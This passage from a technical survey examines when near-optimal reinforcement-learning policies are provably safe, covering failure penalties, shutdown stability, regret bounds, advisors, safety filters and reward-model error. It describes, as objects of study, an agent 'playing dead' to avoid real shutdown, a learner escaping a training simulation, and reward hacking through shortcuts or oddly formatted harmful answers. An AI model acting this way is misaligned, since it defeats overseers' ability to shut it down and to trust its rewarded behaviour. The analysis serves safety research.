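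A larger action gap makes errors rarer but increases the loss from each one. As *Classification-based Approximate Policy Iteration* (2014) explains, a policy is less likely to confuse two actions whose values are far apart, and it loses little by confusing two that are close. *Information-Theoretic Methods for Planning and Learning in Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2016) concludes that the greedy policy loses most when the gap is about as large as the noise in the estimates. It adds that errors can spread between states during training, so that a very bad action looks best because it leads to a region with badly biased values. This can easily happen with rare accidents. If the data contain no falls from the dock, we can't tell from the noise in the ordinary states how wrong the value of driving forward is.

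### A run of small losses

Even with ε = 0.25 in every state, the robot can fall off the dock through actions that each forfeit at most 0.5. Suppose it starts in a state worth 100, and each step towards the edge gives the full reward of 1 but leads to a state with a slightly lower best possible return. After about 110 steps, the robot can be off the dock, in a state worth 0. The discounted loss from the start is about 33, which is within the uniform bound of 50.

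*Issues concerning realizability of Blackwell optimal policies in reinforcement learning* (2019) points out that the action gap measures the value lost by departing from the optimal action only once, so it doesn't measure the difference in value between two policies.

Bellemare, Ostrovski and colleagues (2015), in *Increasing the Action Gap*, give an example in which someone repeatedly chooses whether to eat cake. Eating pays 1 but leads with probability ½ to a permanent bad state worth −2(1 + ε)/γ. Abstaining pays nothing and is optimal, with value 0. Eating once and then abstaining is worth

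1 + γ[½ · 0 − ½ · 2(1 + ε)/γ] = −ε

so the action gap is ε, and an error of ε in Q can be enough to make the greedy policy eat every time. Eating every time loses ε/(1 − γ/2), or 1.98ε at γ = 0.99. With ε = 0.01, the loss is about 0.02, although this policy is certain to end up in a state worth −2.04 that the optimal policy never enters. The loss is tiny because the cake almost pays for the harm. A small return gap therefore doesn't rule out a harm if the reward nearly compensates for it, however large the harm is.

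Bellemare and colleagues change the Bellman operator to enlarge the gap. If an action leads back to the same state, their operator computes its value as if the policy takes that action again, which raises the gap in the cake example from ε to 1.98ε. The change leaves at least one optimal action optimal and keeps suboptimal actions suboptimal. They tested it on a simulated bicycle that has to balance and reach a goal a kilometre away. Each step lasts a hundredth of a second, and a successful ride typically takes 50,000 steps or more, so one wrong action lowers the return very little. They represented the value function on a coarse grid. One cell covered 36 degrees of the angle to the goal, while a single step usually changed that angle by less than 0.2 degrees. At first, policies from ordinary value iteration circled the goal forever, while those from the modified operator soon reached it.

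### Penalties for harm under exact optimality

One response to these examples is to make the penalty for harm so large that no near-optimal policy would cause it. Under mild conditions, a large enough penalty prevents exactly optimal policies from causing harm.

Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, derive a sufficient penalty for problems without randomness. They call a state irrecoverable if every sequence of actions from it leads to a safety violation, as when a car is going too fast to stop before it hits a pedestrian. They assume that the violation then follows within H steps. After a violation, the system stays in the failed state and pays a penalty c per step forever. With rewards between 0 and 1, an unsafe action can earn at most 1 per step for H steps before the penalties begin, and a policy that stays safe earns at least 0. Every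 safe action is therefore better than every unsafe one if

c > 1/γᴴ − 1

At γ = 0.99, the threshold is about 0.11 for H = 10, 1.7 for H = 100 and 151 for H = 500. The penalty must be larger if the car can delay an inevitable crash for longer.

Massiani and colleagues prove that a finite threshold also exists for a penalty applied once, at the moment of failure, if there is a limit on how long an inevitable failure can take. Larger penalties also keep the optimal behaviour safe and don't change which safe behaviour is best. In their example, a satellite earns a reward of 1 for being near the right altitude, whatever its speed, and the penalty had to be 111. With a much smaller penalty, some states where failure was inevitable had higher values than safe ones.

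*ROSARL* (Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues, 2023) allows for chance and defines a safe policy as one that minimises the probability of an unsafe ending. Its threshold for the penalty is the range of the rewards times the longest expected time to finish, divided by a measure of how much the choice of policy affects the chance of a safe ending. This threshold grows without limit as actions have less influence on safety. In practice, the algorithm calculates the penalty from the difference between the highest and lowest value estimates so far, so the penalty depends on the approximate values it is meant to make safe.

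These theorems are about optimal policies, and a penalty just above the threshold does little to prevent a near-optimal policy from failing. Massiani and colleagues describe a problem with γ = 0.1 in which one action is safe and gives no reward, and the other gives a reward of 1 and leads to failure. With a penalty of exactly 10, always failing and never failing have the same return. With a penalty of 10.1, never failing is the only optimal policy, but by their formula the return from always failing is only 0.001 lower. The penalty must therefore be large enough that failing lowers the return by clearly more than the possible error.

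### How penalties affect the error

A larger penalty also widens the range of values. In the setting of Thomas and colleagues, values lie between −c/(1 − γ) and 1/(1 − γ), a range of R = (1 + c)/(1 − γ). Subtracting their two bounds shows that an unsafe action is worse than any safe one by at least

R(γᴴ − 1/(1 + c))

If ε stays the same as c grows, a large enough penalty always rules the unsafe action out. But suppose the error grows in proportion to the range, so that ε = ρR for some relative error ρ. The uniform loss bound 2ε/(1 − γ) is then 200ρR at γ = 0.99, and R cancels when one compares this bound with the cost of the unsafe action. The loss bound rules the action out only if ρ is below (γᴴ − 1/(1 + c))/200. The direct argument about single actions needs ρ to be below (γᴴ − 1/(1 + c))/2. For H = 10, the limits are:

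| Penalty per step, c | Range of values, R | Largest ρ by the loss bound | Largest ρ by the single-action argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 120 | 0.04% | 3.6% |
| 1 | 200 | 0.20% | 20% |
| 10 | 1,100 | 0.41% | 41% |
| 100 | 10,100 | 0.45% | 45% |
| No limit | No limit | 0.45% | 45% |

Raising the penalty from 10 to 100 gains almost nothing. No matter how large the penalty is, the loss bound can't rule out the unsafe action unless the relative error is below half a percent. The single-action argument works with a much larger error, but ρ is the relative error of the final Q-function. If a fitted method makes a relative error in every round, its final error can be 100 times as large, so each round must be accurate to within 0.45% in every state, including those with little or no data.

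Accidents that happen only by chance are much harder to rule out. Suppose a shortcut raises the return by 1 but adds a 1 in 100,000 chance of an accident that lowers it by K. The shortcut is worse than the safe route only if K exceeds 100,000, which is a thousand times the largest return from the task. Its expected loss is then K/100,000 − 1, which must exceed 2ε for the shortcut to be ruled out. If ε = ρK, the relative error ρ must be below 1/200,000, however large K is.

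Thomas and colleagues extend their formula to random transitions in an appendix. They call an action unsafe if its risk of failure is at least p under the best later behaviour, and q is a lower limit on the chance that such an action leads to failure within H steps. Their derivation divides by qγᴴ − p as though it were positive. But they note that q can't exceed p, so this number is negative and no penalty meets the condition as stated. A penalty lowers the value of both slightly risky and very risky actions, so it can reliably separate them only if their risks clearly differ.

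There are good reasons to expect errors to grow with the penalty. Sample-based guarantees such as Jamieson's assume rewards between 0 and 1, and converting them to a wider range multiplies the bound on the loss by the width of that range. Massiani and colleagues say that their analysis no longer holds when a neural network represents the values, because the values of safe and unsafe states then don't vary independently. They leave open whether a finite penalty is enough in that case. Designers can avoid part of the error if they know which states are failures. Thomas and colleagues give those states their exact penalty value during training, but their algorithm must still estimate the values of the irrecoverable states that come before them.

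A relative error small enough for safety can still be too large to show how well a policy does the task. With c = 100, a relative error of 0.1% is about 10, a tenth of the largest return from the task. In experiments on simulated robots, Thomas and colleagues found that larger penalties led to substantially fewer violations but slower learning of the task. Nangue Tasse and colleagues likewise report that penalties that are too small lead to unsafe policies and large ones slow convergence.

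The best penalty size also depends on the problem. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (2025) penalises actions that a safety mechanism has to correct. Only the larger penalties gave stable training and fewer corrections on a simulated quadrotor, but a low penalty worked best in a navigation task where an obstacle always stood between the start and the goal. *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) points out that an optimal policy would never propose an action that needs correcting, but in practice nothing guarantees that the trained policy always acts safely.

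Thomas and colleagues also prove a guarantee that requires the error to have a known sign but not to be small. Their model predicts a set of possible next states that must contain the true one, and their Bellman operator uses the worst state in the set, so the estimates never exceed the true values. With a penalty above the threshold, every unsafe action has an estimate below the lowest return from staying safe. If at least one action in a state has an estimate at or above that return, the greedy action there is safe, however much the estimates understate the true values. Far from the data, the set probably has to include many states, which makes the estimates very low, and there may be no action with a high enough estimate. In their experiments, Thomas and colleagues averaged over the model's predictions because this worked better than taking the worst one, so the theorem doesn't cover the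 policies they trained.

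## Theorems that derive safety from near-optimality, and what they assume

A near-optimal policy can still cause harm that the reward omits, or that comes too rarely or too late to affect the return much. Several results nevertheless derive a safety property from near-optimality, but each adds a premise about the reward function, the decisions involved or the help available to the agent. The safety property usually depends more on that premise than on near-optimality.

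### Shutdown in a similar environment

An agent that shuts down as intended during testing may meet a slightly different environment in deployment. Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna (2024), in *Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents*, study when it will still shut down there. They represent shutdown as a set of states that the agent can't leave, and they count a policy as near-optimal only if its performance loss is below some number B in every state. Subject to a condition explained below, they prove the following:

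If every policy with a loss below B reaches shutdown within N steps on average, then in any sufficiently similar environment every policy with a loss below B/2 reaches shutdown within N + 1 steps on average.

The first half is an assumption about the reward function. It holds, for example, if the agent can shut down at any time and gets a reward of −1 for each step before it does. At γ = 0.99, a policy that never shuts down loses 100. A policy that loses less than 50 must therefore shut down eventually, and in this example it does so in fewer than 100 steps on average.

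A small return gap doesn't guarantee a finite average time to shutdown. If a policy has a 1% chance of entering a state where it never shuts down, its average time to shutdown is infinite, but its return gap can be as small as 1. The uniform bound excludes this policy because it applies in every state, and the policy's loss in that state is 100.

To measure similarity, Gunter and colleagues use a bisimulation metric. Two states are close if every action gives similar rewards in both and leads to similar next states. With one common choice of weights, the distance between state s₁ of one environment and state s₂ of another is

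d(s₁,s₂) = max over a of [(1 − γ)|r₁(s₁,a) − r₂(s₂,a)| + γW(P₁(·|s₁,a), P₂(·|s₂,a))]

W is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance, measured by d, that probability must move between states to turn one distribution over next states into the other. This makes the definition of d circular, but the right-hand side is a contraction in d, so exactly one function satisfies it. The distance between two environments is the largest distance from any state in either one to the nearest state in the other.

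With these weights, the optimal values of two states differ by at most d/(1 − γ). If the two environments are close enough, a policy with a loss below B/2 in the new one therefore corresponds to a policy with a loss below B in the old one. By assumption, the policy in the old environment shuts down within N steps on average. The rest of the proof shows that the transition probabilities are also nearly the same, so the average time to shutdown rises by at most one step in the new environment.

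This last part fails if some other state closely resembles shutdown. Moving probability between two nearly identical states adds almost nothing to the distance, so the distance can be tiny despite a large change in where the agent ends up. Gunter and colleagues construct such a case by adding a state that looks like shutdown, except that one action has a small chance of leading back to normal operation. They call this "playing dead", after a behaviour observed in digital organisms in evolution experiments. With rewards between 0 and 1, γ = 0.99 and an escape chance of one in a million per step, the agent stays in that state for a million steps on average, and the state's distance from real shutdown is only about 0.0001.

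In their construction, every transition that used to lead to shutdown now leads to the new state. No policy can shut down any more, so the example proves that the theorem needs another condition but doesn't show an agent choosing to avoid shutdown. To add that choice, suppose the agent has two off switches and only one of them, the false switch, now leads to playing dead. Playing dead is worth up to 0.01 more than shutting down, so the optimal policy uses the false switch, and a near-optimal policy may use either.

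The extra condition excludes such states. If the two environments must be within distance d of each other, every state in the new environment other than shutdown must be more than √d away from shutdown. Someone therefore has to know that the deployment environment contains no state that closely resembles shutdown but isn't shutdown.

The required similarity can also be extreme. Suppose a policy has a 1 in 1,000 chance of shutting down at each step, so N = 1,000. Lowering that chance by 10⁻⁶ adds about one step to the average time before shutdown. The proof guarantees only that transition probabilities change by at most √d, so keeping changes to 10⁻⁶ would require d to be about 10⁻¹². Gunter and colleagues add that an agent isn't safe just because it eventually shuts down, since it may resist shutdown or do harm first. They expect proving near-optimality to be extraordinarily difficult in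 all but the most constrained settings.

The paper's second theorem applies to a fixed policy, such as a language model, and doesn't assume near-optimality. It bounds how much the policy's probability of shutting down can fall when its inputs and the environment change slightly. Developers can estimate the initial probability by running the model many times. But the bound is loose for a policy that shuts down slowly. If the chance of still running shrinks by 0.1% per step in the long run, the bound allows the probability of shutdown to fall by about a million times the size of the change.

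### Regret when no single decision matters much

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, starts from situations in which people care only about a system's average behaviour over a long time. He calls these low-stakes. His argument uses regret, the total utility a system loses over a series of decisions compared with an aligned system. The bound on regret has the order ρk√T, where:

- ρ is the most that one decision can change total expected utility if an aligned system makes all later decisions;
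- k is the delay, counted in decisions, before the system has learned from its latest data;
- T is the number of decisions.

As in the performance difference lemma, the regret is the sum of what each decision loses if all later decisions are aligned. Online gradient descent, which updates the system as new data arrive, keeps this sum within the bound when the loss function is convex, even if the inputs change over time. The system may behave badly on new inputs for a while, but it retrains on them before the losses grow large.

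Suppose each decision is worth up to 1, ρ = 1 and k = 100. Ignoring constants, the bound after a million decisions is 100,000, or 10% of the maximum total value. After 100 million decisions, the bound is 1% of the maximum.

If one decision can permanently destroy all later value, ρ is as large as the total value. With a million decisions and k = 1, the bound is a billion, which is a thousand times the total value. Retraining doesn't help, because the system learns that the decision was bad only after making it.

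Even in the low-stakes case, the argument assumes someone can compute the utility of each decision exactly. Christiano uses it to separate the problem of finding a good objective from the problem of avoiding catastrophes. Neural networks don't have convex losses, so he argues only heuristically that they would do nearly as well as the best model training can find. He also warns that low-stakes decisions can be dangerous in combination, because a situation may deteriorate through thousands of small steps that no human understands, and an objective based on human judgement may miss the harm.

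Christiano treats catastrophes as a separate learning problem, which he finds harder to formulate. *Online Learning 2* gives one formal version, based on an idea of Jessica Taylor's. A learner chooses among several policies. During an exploration phase, it can try dangerous policies without harm, because they act in a simulation or because human overseers only evaluate their proposals. The learner's payoff is its reward minus 1/τ times the risk of catastrophe, where τ is a small tolerance.

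In this setting, near-optimality does imply safety. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and at least one policy has no risk. The best payoff is then at least 0, so a policy within η of the best has a payoff of at least −η. Its reward is at most 1, so its risk can't exceed τ(1 + η). If τ is one in a million and η is 1, the risk is at most two in a million.

Finding a near-optimal policy is the difficult part. Payoffs can be as low as −1/τ, and the number of samples a standard method needs grows with the square of their range, which is about 10¹² here. Taylor proposes sampling from a guessed distribution over the inputs that cause catastrophes. If this distribution gives every dangerous input at least 1/a of its probability among actual catastrophes, the number of samples grows with a² instead, which is 10,000 for a = 100. According to a comment under the post, even this quadratic growth is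 almost certainly avoidable.

The guess has the same role as data coverage in the bounds for fitted methods. If it assigns zero probability to some kind of catastrophe, a is infinite and the bound guarantees nothing. The method also assumes that the learner can't escape the simulation during the exploration phase.

### An advisor who knows the traps

Most regret bounds in reinforcement learning assume that an agent can recover from its mistakes or start again in a new episode. Neither is possible after a trap, an action that permanently lowers the best achievable reward. Suppose an agent doesn't know which of two environments it is in, and going left destroys all future reward in one while going right does so in the other. Whichever action it tries first is ruinous in one of them, so trial and error can't give a good guarantee for both.

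*Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor* (Kosoy, 2017) lets the agent delegate any action to an advisor. The agent has a finite list of possible environments and knows how the advisor would behave in each. The advisor must be "sane", meaning that it never takes an action that lowers the best achievable long-run average reward, and that it takes a nearly optimal action with at least some fixed probability.

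Kosoy proves that the agent's return, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, is then within order (1 − γ)^(1/4) of the optimum in every environment on the list. The bound goes to zero as γ approaches 1, but halving it requires a planning horizon 16 times as long.

The algorithm repeatedly picks one environment at random, according to its current probability, and plans for it over a stretch of steps. Before acting, it checks roughly whether the advisor might take the same action in every environment still plausible. If so, the action can't be a trap. Otherwise the agent delegates and learns from what the advisor does. In the example with two environments, watching the advisor go right once rules out the environment where going right is a trap. Each delegation gives some information about the environment, so the number of delegations grows only as the fourth root of the horizon.

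Kosoy also allows for corrupt states, in which the reward signal and the advisor become unreliable. The advisor must then keep the system out of such states, and nearly optimal behaviour must be possible without entering them.

The guarantee therefore depends mainly on the advisor's knowledge of the traps. Kosoy calls this requirement unrealistic for humans, and it rules out using an AI system to prevent a catastrophe that its advisor couldn't prevent alone. Kosoy later relaxed the requirement for states where a catastrophe is already threatening, so that the advisor may lose some long-term value there. In one example, disaster may strike at any step until someone enters the right n-digit binary code. The advisor recognises the right code but can only search at random, so it almost certainly fails when n is large. The agent searches systematically and uses the advisor to check its attempts,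 and its chance of disaster goes to zero as n grows.

The definition of a trap also leaves out some irreversible harms. If an accident reduces reward once by a fixed amount and later rewards are as high as before, the long-run average doesn't change, so the accident isn't a trap and a sane advisor may cause it.

### Near-optimal social welfare

*Can an AI Agent Safely Run a Government?* (Berdoz and Wattenhofer) defines an aligned agent as one that maximises expected discounted social welfare. The reward is an average of the utilities that citizens report for each state of society. A policy is "probably approximately aligned" if, in any given state, its performance loss is below a chosen tolerance with high probability. The paper therefore defines alignment as near-optimality, and its theorem concerns when such a policy exists.

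Their policy uses a world model, which predicts the probability of each next state. It simulates possible futures, asks a sample of citizens to rate them and takes the action with the highest estimated value. The proof extends the bound for greedy policies to estimates that are sometimes badly wrong. If each estimate is within ε of the true value except with probability φ, and values have a range of R, the loss is at most

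(2ε + 2φR)/(1 − γ)

At γ = 0.99 with R = 100, the second term is 20,000φ, so φ must be below 0.00005 to keep that term under 1.

The world model must be accurate for every state and action. Berdoz and Wattenhofer measure its error by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares two probability distributions and is infinite if the model gives zero probability to something that can happen. For utilities between 0 and 1, the divergence must be below B²(1 − γ)⁶/8, where B is the tolerated loss. With B = 1 and γ = 0.99, this limit is about 1.3 × 10⁻¹³. If an action causes an accident once in 100,000 times and the model predicts half that rate, the divergence is about 1.9 × 10⁻⁶, about 15 million times the limit.

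Planning is just as demanding, because for the same tolerance the policy must look more than 1,100 steps ahead and simulate billions of outcomes at each step. Berdoz and Wattenhofer conclude that such policies are unlikely to be a primary tool for social decisions.

They therefore turn to a weaker property. A policy is "safe" if, with high probability, each action it may take leads to states from which the best possible policy would still achieve an average welfare of at least ω. The action itself needn't be close to optimal. A filter can enforce this property on any policy, including a language model whose workings nobody understands, by allowing only actions whose estimated value is at least

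γω + U + α

Here U is the largest utility in one step and α is a bound on the estimation error. If an action's true value is at least γω + U, the next states must contribute at least γω, because the immediate reward contributes at most U. Their average optimal value is therefore at least ω. Adding α allows for errors in the estimate.

The guarantee still holds with a less accurate model, but the filter becomes stricter. With utilities between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, a divergence of 2 × 10⁻⁶ makes α at least 20. At 5 × 10⁻⁵, α is at least 100, so the threshold exceeds the largest possible value and the filter blocks every action. Berdoz and Wattenhofer acknowledge that a policy with a poor model will refuse to act. In a real government, refusing to act also has consequences, which their definition of a safe policy doesn't cover.

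The definition also averages over next states. If ω = 80 and the best states are worth 100, an action with a 20% chance of leading to a worthless state can still count as safe.

### Filtering actions outside the reward

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) separates safety from the return. Its safety-critical MDP contains a set of failure states that the agent must avoid with probability 1. The safe set is the largest set of states from which some policy can avoid failure forever. A perfect filter allows each proposed action if all possible next states are in the safe set, and otherwise replaces it with an action that meets this condition.

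The agent trains with the filter in place, as if it were part of the environment. Oh and colleagues prove that every episode that starts in the safe set stays there. They also prove that if a policy's loss in the filtered environment is at most B in every state, then its loss compared with the best safe policy is also at most B. The filter never changes the actions of a safe policy, so the best safe policy earns the same return with or without it. Any policy becomes safe once its actions pass through the filter, so no filtered policy can earn more than the best safe policy.

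The safety guarantee here depends entirely on the filter, so a policy that acts at random is just as safe as a near-optimal one. But a perfect filter may not exist. If every action near the loading dock has some chance, however small, of making the warehouse robot slip over the edge, the whole area lies outside the safe set. If such a slip is possible everywhere, the safe set is empty and the theorem doesn't apply.

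Oh and colleagues compared two approximate filters on a simulated car. One used a neural network to estimate whether a state was safe. The other simulated the proposed action followed by a backup policy, and allowed the action only if this brought the car to a state known to be safe, such as a standstill. They trained with five random seeds on each of two tasks, for 100,000 steps on one and 150,000 on the other. The simulating filter had no violations. The neural filter had some, because of errors in its estimates, but fewer than either of the two unfiltered methods. With either filter, the final return matched or exceeded that of the unfiltered methods.

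Standard dynamic programming can compute an exact safety value only for problems with up to about six continuous dimensions, and this benchmark has more than 40. The neural filter therefore relies on an approximate safety value, which can also have errors.

### When the value function measures safety

In reachability analysis, the value function describes safety directly. Let ℓ(s) be the distance from state s to failure, with a negative sign once the system has failed. For a system without randomness, the safety value is

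Z(s) = max over policies of the smallest ℓ(s_t) at any time t

Some policy can keep the system safe from s onward if Z(s) is positive, but no policy can if Z(s) is negative. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026) describes how the sign of Z identifies the largest possible safe set.

A uniform error bound then becomes a safety margin. If an estimate Ẑ is within ε of Z in every state, any state with Ẑ(s) > ε is safe. *HJ-Gauss* (2026) uses this rule to classify a state as safe if its estimate is above ε, unsafe if it is below −ε, and undetermined in between. If the robot's safety value is in metres and ε = 0.2, the robot has to treat any state with an estimate of 0.2 metres or less as possibly unsafe. The margin contains no factor of 1/(1 − γ), because the rule classifies one state at a time. But part of the error bound in *HJ-Gauss* doesn't shrink with more computation.

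The margin guarantees that a safe policy exists, but acting greedily on Ẑ may still be unsafe. Each greedy action can lead to a state whose true safety value is up to 2ε lower than that of the best reachable next state, and after enough steps the value may be negative. A filter that allows only moves to states with Ẑ > ε prevents this, but the robot may reach a safe state from which the filter allows no move.

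An estimate whose errors all have the right sign solves both problems. Suppose that in every state

Ẑ(s) ≤ min{ℓ(s), max over a of Ẑ(s′)}

where s′ is the next state after action a. If Ẑ(s) is positive, then ℓ(s) is positive and some action leads to a state where Ẑ is at least as high. The greedy policy can therefore continue forever without failing, however far Ẑ lies below the true value. A function that satisfies such an inequality is a subsolution. Thomas and colleagues used a similar idea when they made their value estimates too low on purpose.

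Jang and Xiao (2026), in *Reliable Conditioned Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability via Subsolution Learning on Exact Local Windows*, explain why the sign of the error matters in practice. When one network covers many arrangements of obstacles, its errors can have either sign, so it can wrongly mark states as safe in rare arrangements. They train the network towards a subsolution and search for counterexamples during training. In simulation, their method had almost no collisions.

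*ConDR* (2026) also trains towards a subsolution and adds a margin for errors in the model of the system. An exact solution with margin m overstates the danger by at most m times the remaining time, so a margin of 0.01 per second over ten seconds lowers the safety value by at most 0.1. For a trained network, the subsolution inequality has to hold in every state, and checking sampled states can miss the ones where it fails.

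Estimating Z by ordinary value iteration is difficult because the Bellman operator for Z isn't a contraction. If a robot can stay forever in a place one metre from danger, the true value is 1, but every value up to 1 satisfies the exact equation Z = min{1, Z}. An estimate can therefore have a Bellman residual of zero and still be wrong.

Discounting restores the contraction. *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* (El-Hajj, Solanki and colleagues, 2026) multiplies the distance at each future time by a discount that shrinks with time. The discount never changes the sign of a distance, so the sign of the value still shows exactly whether the system can reach its target or, in the safety version, avoid failure. But discounting also shrinks the values, so a small estimation error can still hide a late failure, as with the safety scores in *TAIL-Safe*.

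*Contract2Reach* obtains a contraction without discounting. It divides time into slices and works backwards from the last one, mixing the known values of the next slice with the unknown values of the current slice. If the two have equal weight, the contraction factor is ½, and an error of κ in every update causes a value error of at most 2κ within a slice. Errors from later slices carry over in full, so the total can reach 200κ after 100 slices. The algorithm also uses the lower of two estimates as its training target, to reduce the chance of marking an unsafe state as safe.

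For random environments, *Safe Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Information Space Reachability* (2026) defines a value that equals the probability of staying safe throughout an episode of random length. A policy whose value is B below optimal therefore has a probability of failure exactly B above the minimum. The bound for greedy policies still multiplies the estimation error by its usual factor, which is about 200 at γ = 0.99, so an error of 0.000001 in every estimate can raise the probability of failure by up to 0.0002.

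Some methods give up the uniform bound and certify most states instead. *Contingency-Aware Planning via Certified Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2026) samples states that its network classifies as good and certifies that such a state is good with a stated probability. If every sampled state passes, about 460,000 samples are enough to show with 99% confidence that fewer than 1 in 100,000 such states would fail. This limits how common errors are but doesn't rule out an error at a particular dangerous state.

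### Which premise carries the weight

The approaches differ in how much they ask of near-optimality and in what someone must know about danger beforehand.

| Approach | Role of near-optimality in safety | Main premise |
|---|---|---|
| Shutdown theorem of Gunter and colleagues | Required in every state | Avoiding shutdown loses too much return, and no other state resembles shutdown |
| Christiano's low-stakes argument | Required on average over many decisions | No small set of decisions matters much |
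| Learning with catastrophes in *Online Learning 2* | Limits the risk through a large penalty | The guess covers every kind of catastrophe |
| Delegation in Kosoy | Follows from the advisor's help | The advisor never enters a trap |
| Aligned policies of Berdoz and Wattenhofer | Is the definition of alignment | The world model is accurate for every action |
| Filtered actions in Oh and colleagues | None | The filter is perfect and episodes start in the safe set |
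| Safety values | None, if a bound on value error certifies the state | The error bound or inequality holds in every state |

If the robot's data contain no state in which the dock's barrier is missing, a high return in the usual states can't show that any of these premises holds. The advisor has to recognise the missing barrier, the world model has to predict the fall, or the filter has to block the move towards the edge. The low-stakes argument doesn't apply if a fall is irreversible. Filtering has the advantage that designers can check the filter separately from the policy, and can reuse it for other tasks as long as the environment and the set of failures stay the same.

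## Bounds that start from error in the reward function

Apart from Singh and Yee's term for errors in the rewards, the bounds so far assume the reward function is correct. Designers often can't write down exactly what they want, so they train a reward model on human judgements or use a proxy, a reward that is easier to specify or measure than the real goal. A policy can then be exactly optimal for its training reward and still perform badly under the true one.

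### A reward that is nearly right everywhere

Let r be the true reward, r̂ the learned one and π̂ an optimal policy for r̂. If r̂ is within η of r for every state and action, then in every state

V*(s) − V^π̂(s) ≤ 2η/(1 − γ)

Both values on the left use the true reward. For the proof, write V̂^π for the value of a policy π under r̂. Changing the reward doesn't change which states a policy visits, so V^π and V̂^π differ by at most η(1 + γ + γ² + …) = η/(1 − γ). The loss splits into three parts:

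V* − V^π̂ = (V^π* − V̂^π*) + (V̂^π* − V̂^π̂) + (V̂^π̂ − V^π̂)

The outer two terms are at most η/(1 − γ) each, and the middle term is never positive because π̂ is optimal for r̂. If the value of the trained policy π̂ is instead up to B below the optimum for r̂, the bound grows by B. *The Plug-in Approach for Average-Reward and Discounted MDPs* (2024) uses a lemma of this kind to show that an optimal policy for slightly perturbed rewards is near-optimal for the original ones.

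The bound of 2η/(1 − γ) is tight. Suppose the true reward per step is 2η in one room and 0 in another, and the learned reward is η in both. The policy may then stay in the zero-reward room forever and lose 2η/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.99 this is 200η. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no policy can lose more than 100, so the bound is uninformative once η reaches 0.5.

### Actions can jump while the return barely changes

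Xu (2025), in *The Policy Cliff*, studies how the optimal policy responds to small changes in the reward. The optimal values respond smoothly, since a reward change of at most η moves Q* by at most η/(1 − γ). The best action therefore stays the same in any state where the action gap exceeds 2η/(1 − γ), or 200η at γ = 0.99. (Substituting the change in Q* into the bound for greedy policies would give a loss of 2η/(1 − γ)², which is 100 times looser than the direct proof at this γ.)

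When two actions tie for optimal in a state, an arbitrarily small change in the reward function can break the tie. Xu raises Q* for one of the tied actions by a small amount x and uses the Bellman equation to find the reward function that gives these new values. It differs from the old one by at most (1 + γ)x, but the raised action is now the only optimal one in that state, so a policy that takes the other action is no longer optimal.

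Switching between tied actions does not reduce the return under the original reward, because both actions were optimal. For near ties, the uniform bound still limits the loss to 2η/(1 − γ). But the tied actions may differ in some harm that the reward omits. If a route along the edge of the loading dock has the same return as a route through the aisle, an arbitrarily small change in the reward can move the warehouse robot from one to the other.

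Xu proves that adding a bonus for randomness, called entropy regularization, makes the policy change smoothly. In its usual form, the policy takes each action with probability proportional to exp(Q/τ), where τ is the temperature. With τ = 0.1, an action whose value is 0.01 higher than the alternative is chosen about 52.5% of the time. This removes the jump, but the robot now takes the route along the edge about half the time.

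Xu explains several failures of language models in this way. For instance, a reward given only for a correct final answer does not favor sound reasoning over a shortcut with an invented justification.

### A reward that is right on average

Training limits a reward model's average error on its data, not its largest error. In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) study "error-regret mismatch", in which a reward model has low average error but its optimal policy has large regret. They call a data distribution safe, for a given error tolerance and regret limit, if every reward model within the tolerance leads only to policies whose regret is within the limit. A single reward model that breaks this condition makes the distribution unsafe, however unlikely training is to produce it.

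Their positive result is that any distribution covering every state and action is safe if the tolerance is small enough. The uniform bound shows why. If the rarest state and action make up a share p of the data, a mean error of η̄ limits the error there to η̄/p, and the loss is at most

2η̄/(p(1 − γ))

Fluri and colleagues find the same dependence on the rarest case and show that their bound is tight up to a factor. If γ = 0.99 and the dock edge makes up p = 1/100,000 of the robot's data, guaranteeing a loss of at most 1 requires a mean error of at most 0.00000005.

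The negative result assumes a fixed tolerance for the reward model's mean error. Suppose a bad policy stays among states and actions that make up a very small share of the data. A reward model can then overrate all of them enough to make that policy optimal under the learned reward, while keeping its mean error within the tolerance. In the robot example, suppose the true reward is 0.9 per step in the aisle and 0 at the dock edge, and the learned reward is correct except that it assigns 1 to the edge. Its mean error is 0.00001. The best policy for the learned reward drives to the edge and stays there, which loses about 89 of a possible 90 in true return.

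Collecting more, different data may not help. If there are more than 100 bad policies and no two of them share a state and action, at least one must account for less than 1% of any dataset. With an error tolerance of 1% of the reward's range, every data distribution is therefore unsafe. Fluri and colleagues think chatbots may be in this position, because a harmful request can be answered in many styles. Their example is a harmful answer with every space replaced by a cat emoji, which a reward model has probably never learned to penalise.

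### Why a penalty for unusual answers may not be enough

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare answers, a reward model learns from the comparisons, and a language model trains to maximize the predicted reward. Developers usually subtract from this reward a penalty proportional to the language model's Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from a reference model, to discourage answers that the reference model would rarely give.

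Fluri and colleagues prove that the mismatch remains under this penalty. Data from the reference model are unsafe if, for every prompt, the model gives some bad answer with a sufficiently low but positive probability. This is because the penalty grows only with the logarithm of the answer's rarity. With a penalty weight of 0.1, an answer of probability one in a billion needs a reward about 2.1 higher than the others to reach a probability of one half, since 0.1 × ln(10⁹) ≈ 2.1. Overrating it by that much adds only about 0.000000002 to the mean error.

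These worst-case results treat the reward learner as a black box, so they don't estimate how often real training produces such a reward model. Fluri and colleagues call them weak evidence that current alignment methods aren't ready for high-stakes use. They also derive an exact test, a set of linear inequalities that a distribution must satisfy to be safe without a penalty. But constructing the inequalities requires the true reward and the transition probabilities, which limits the test to small examples.

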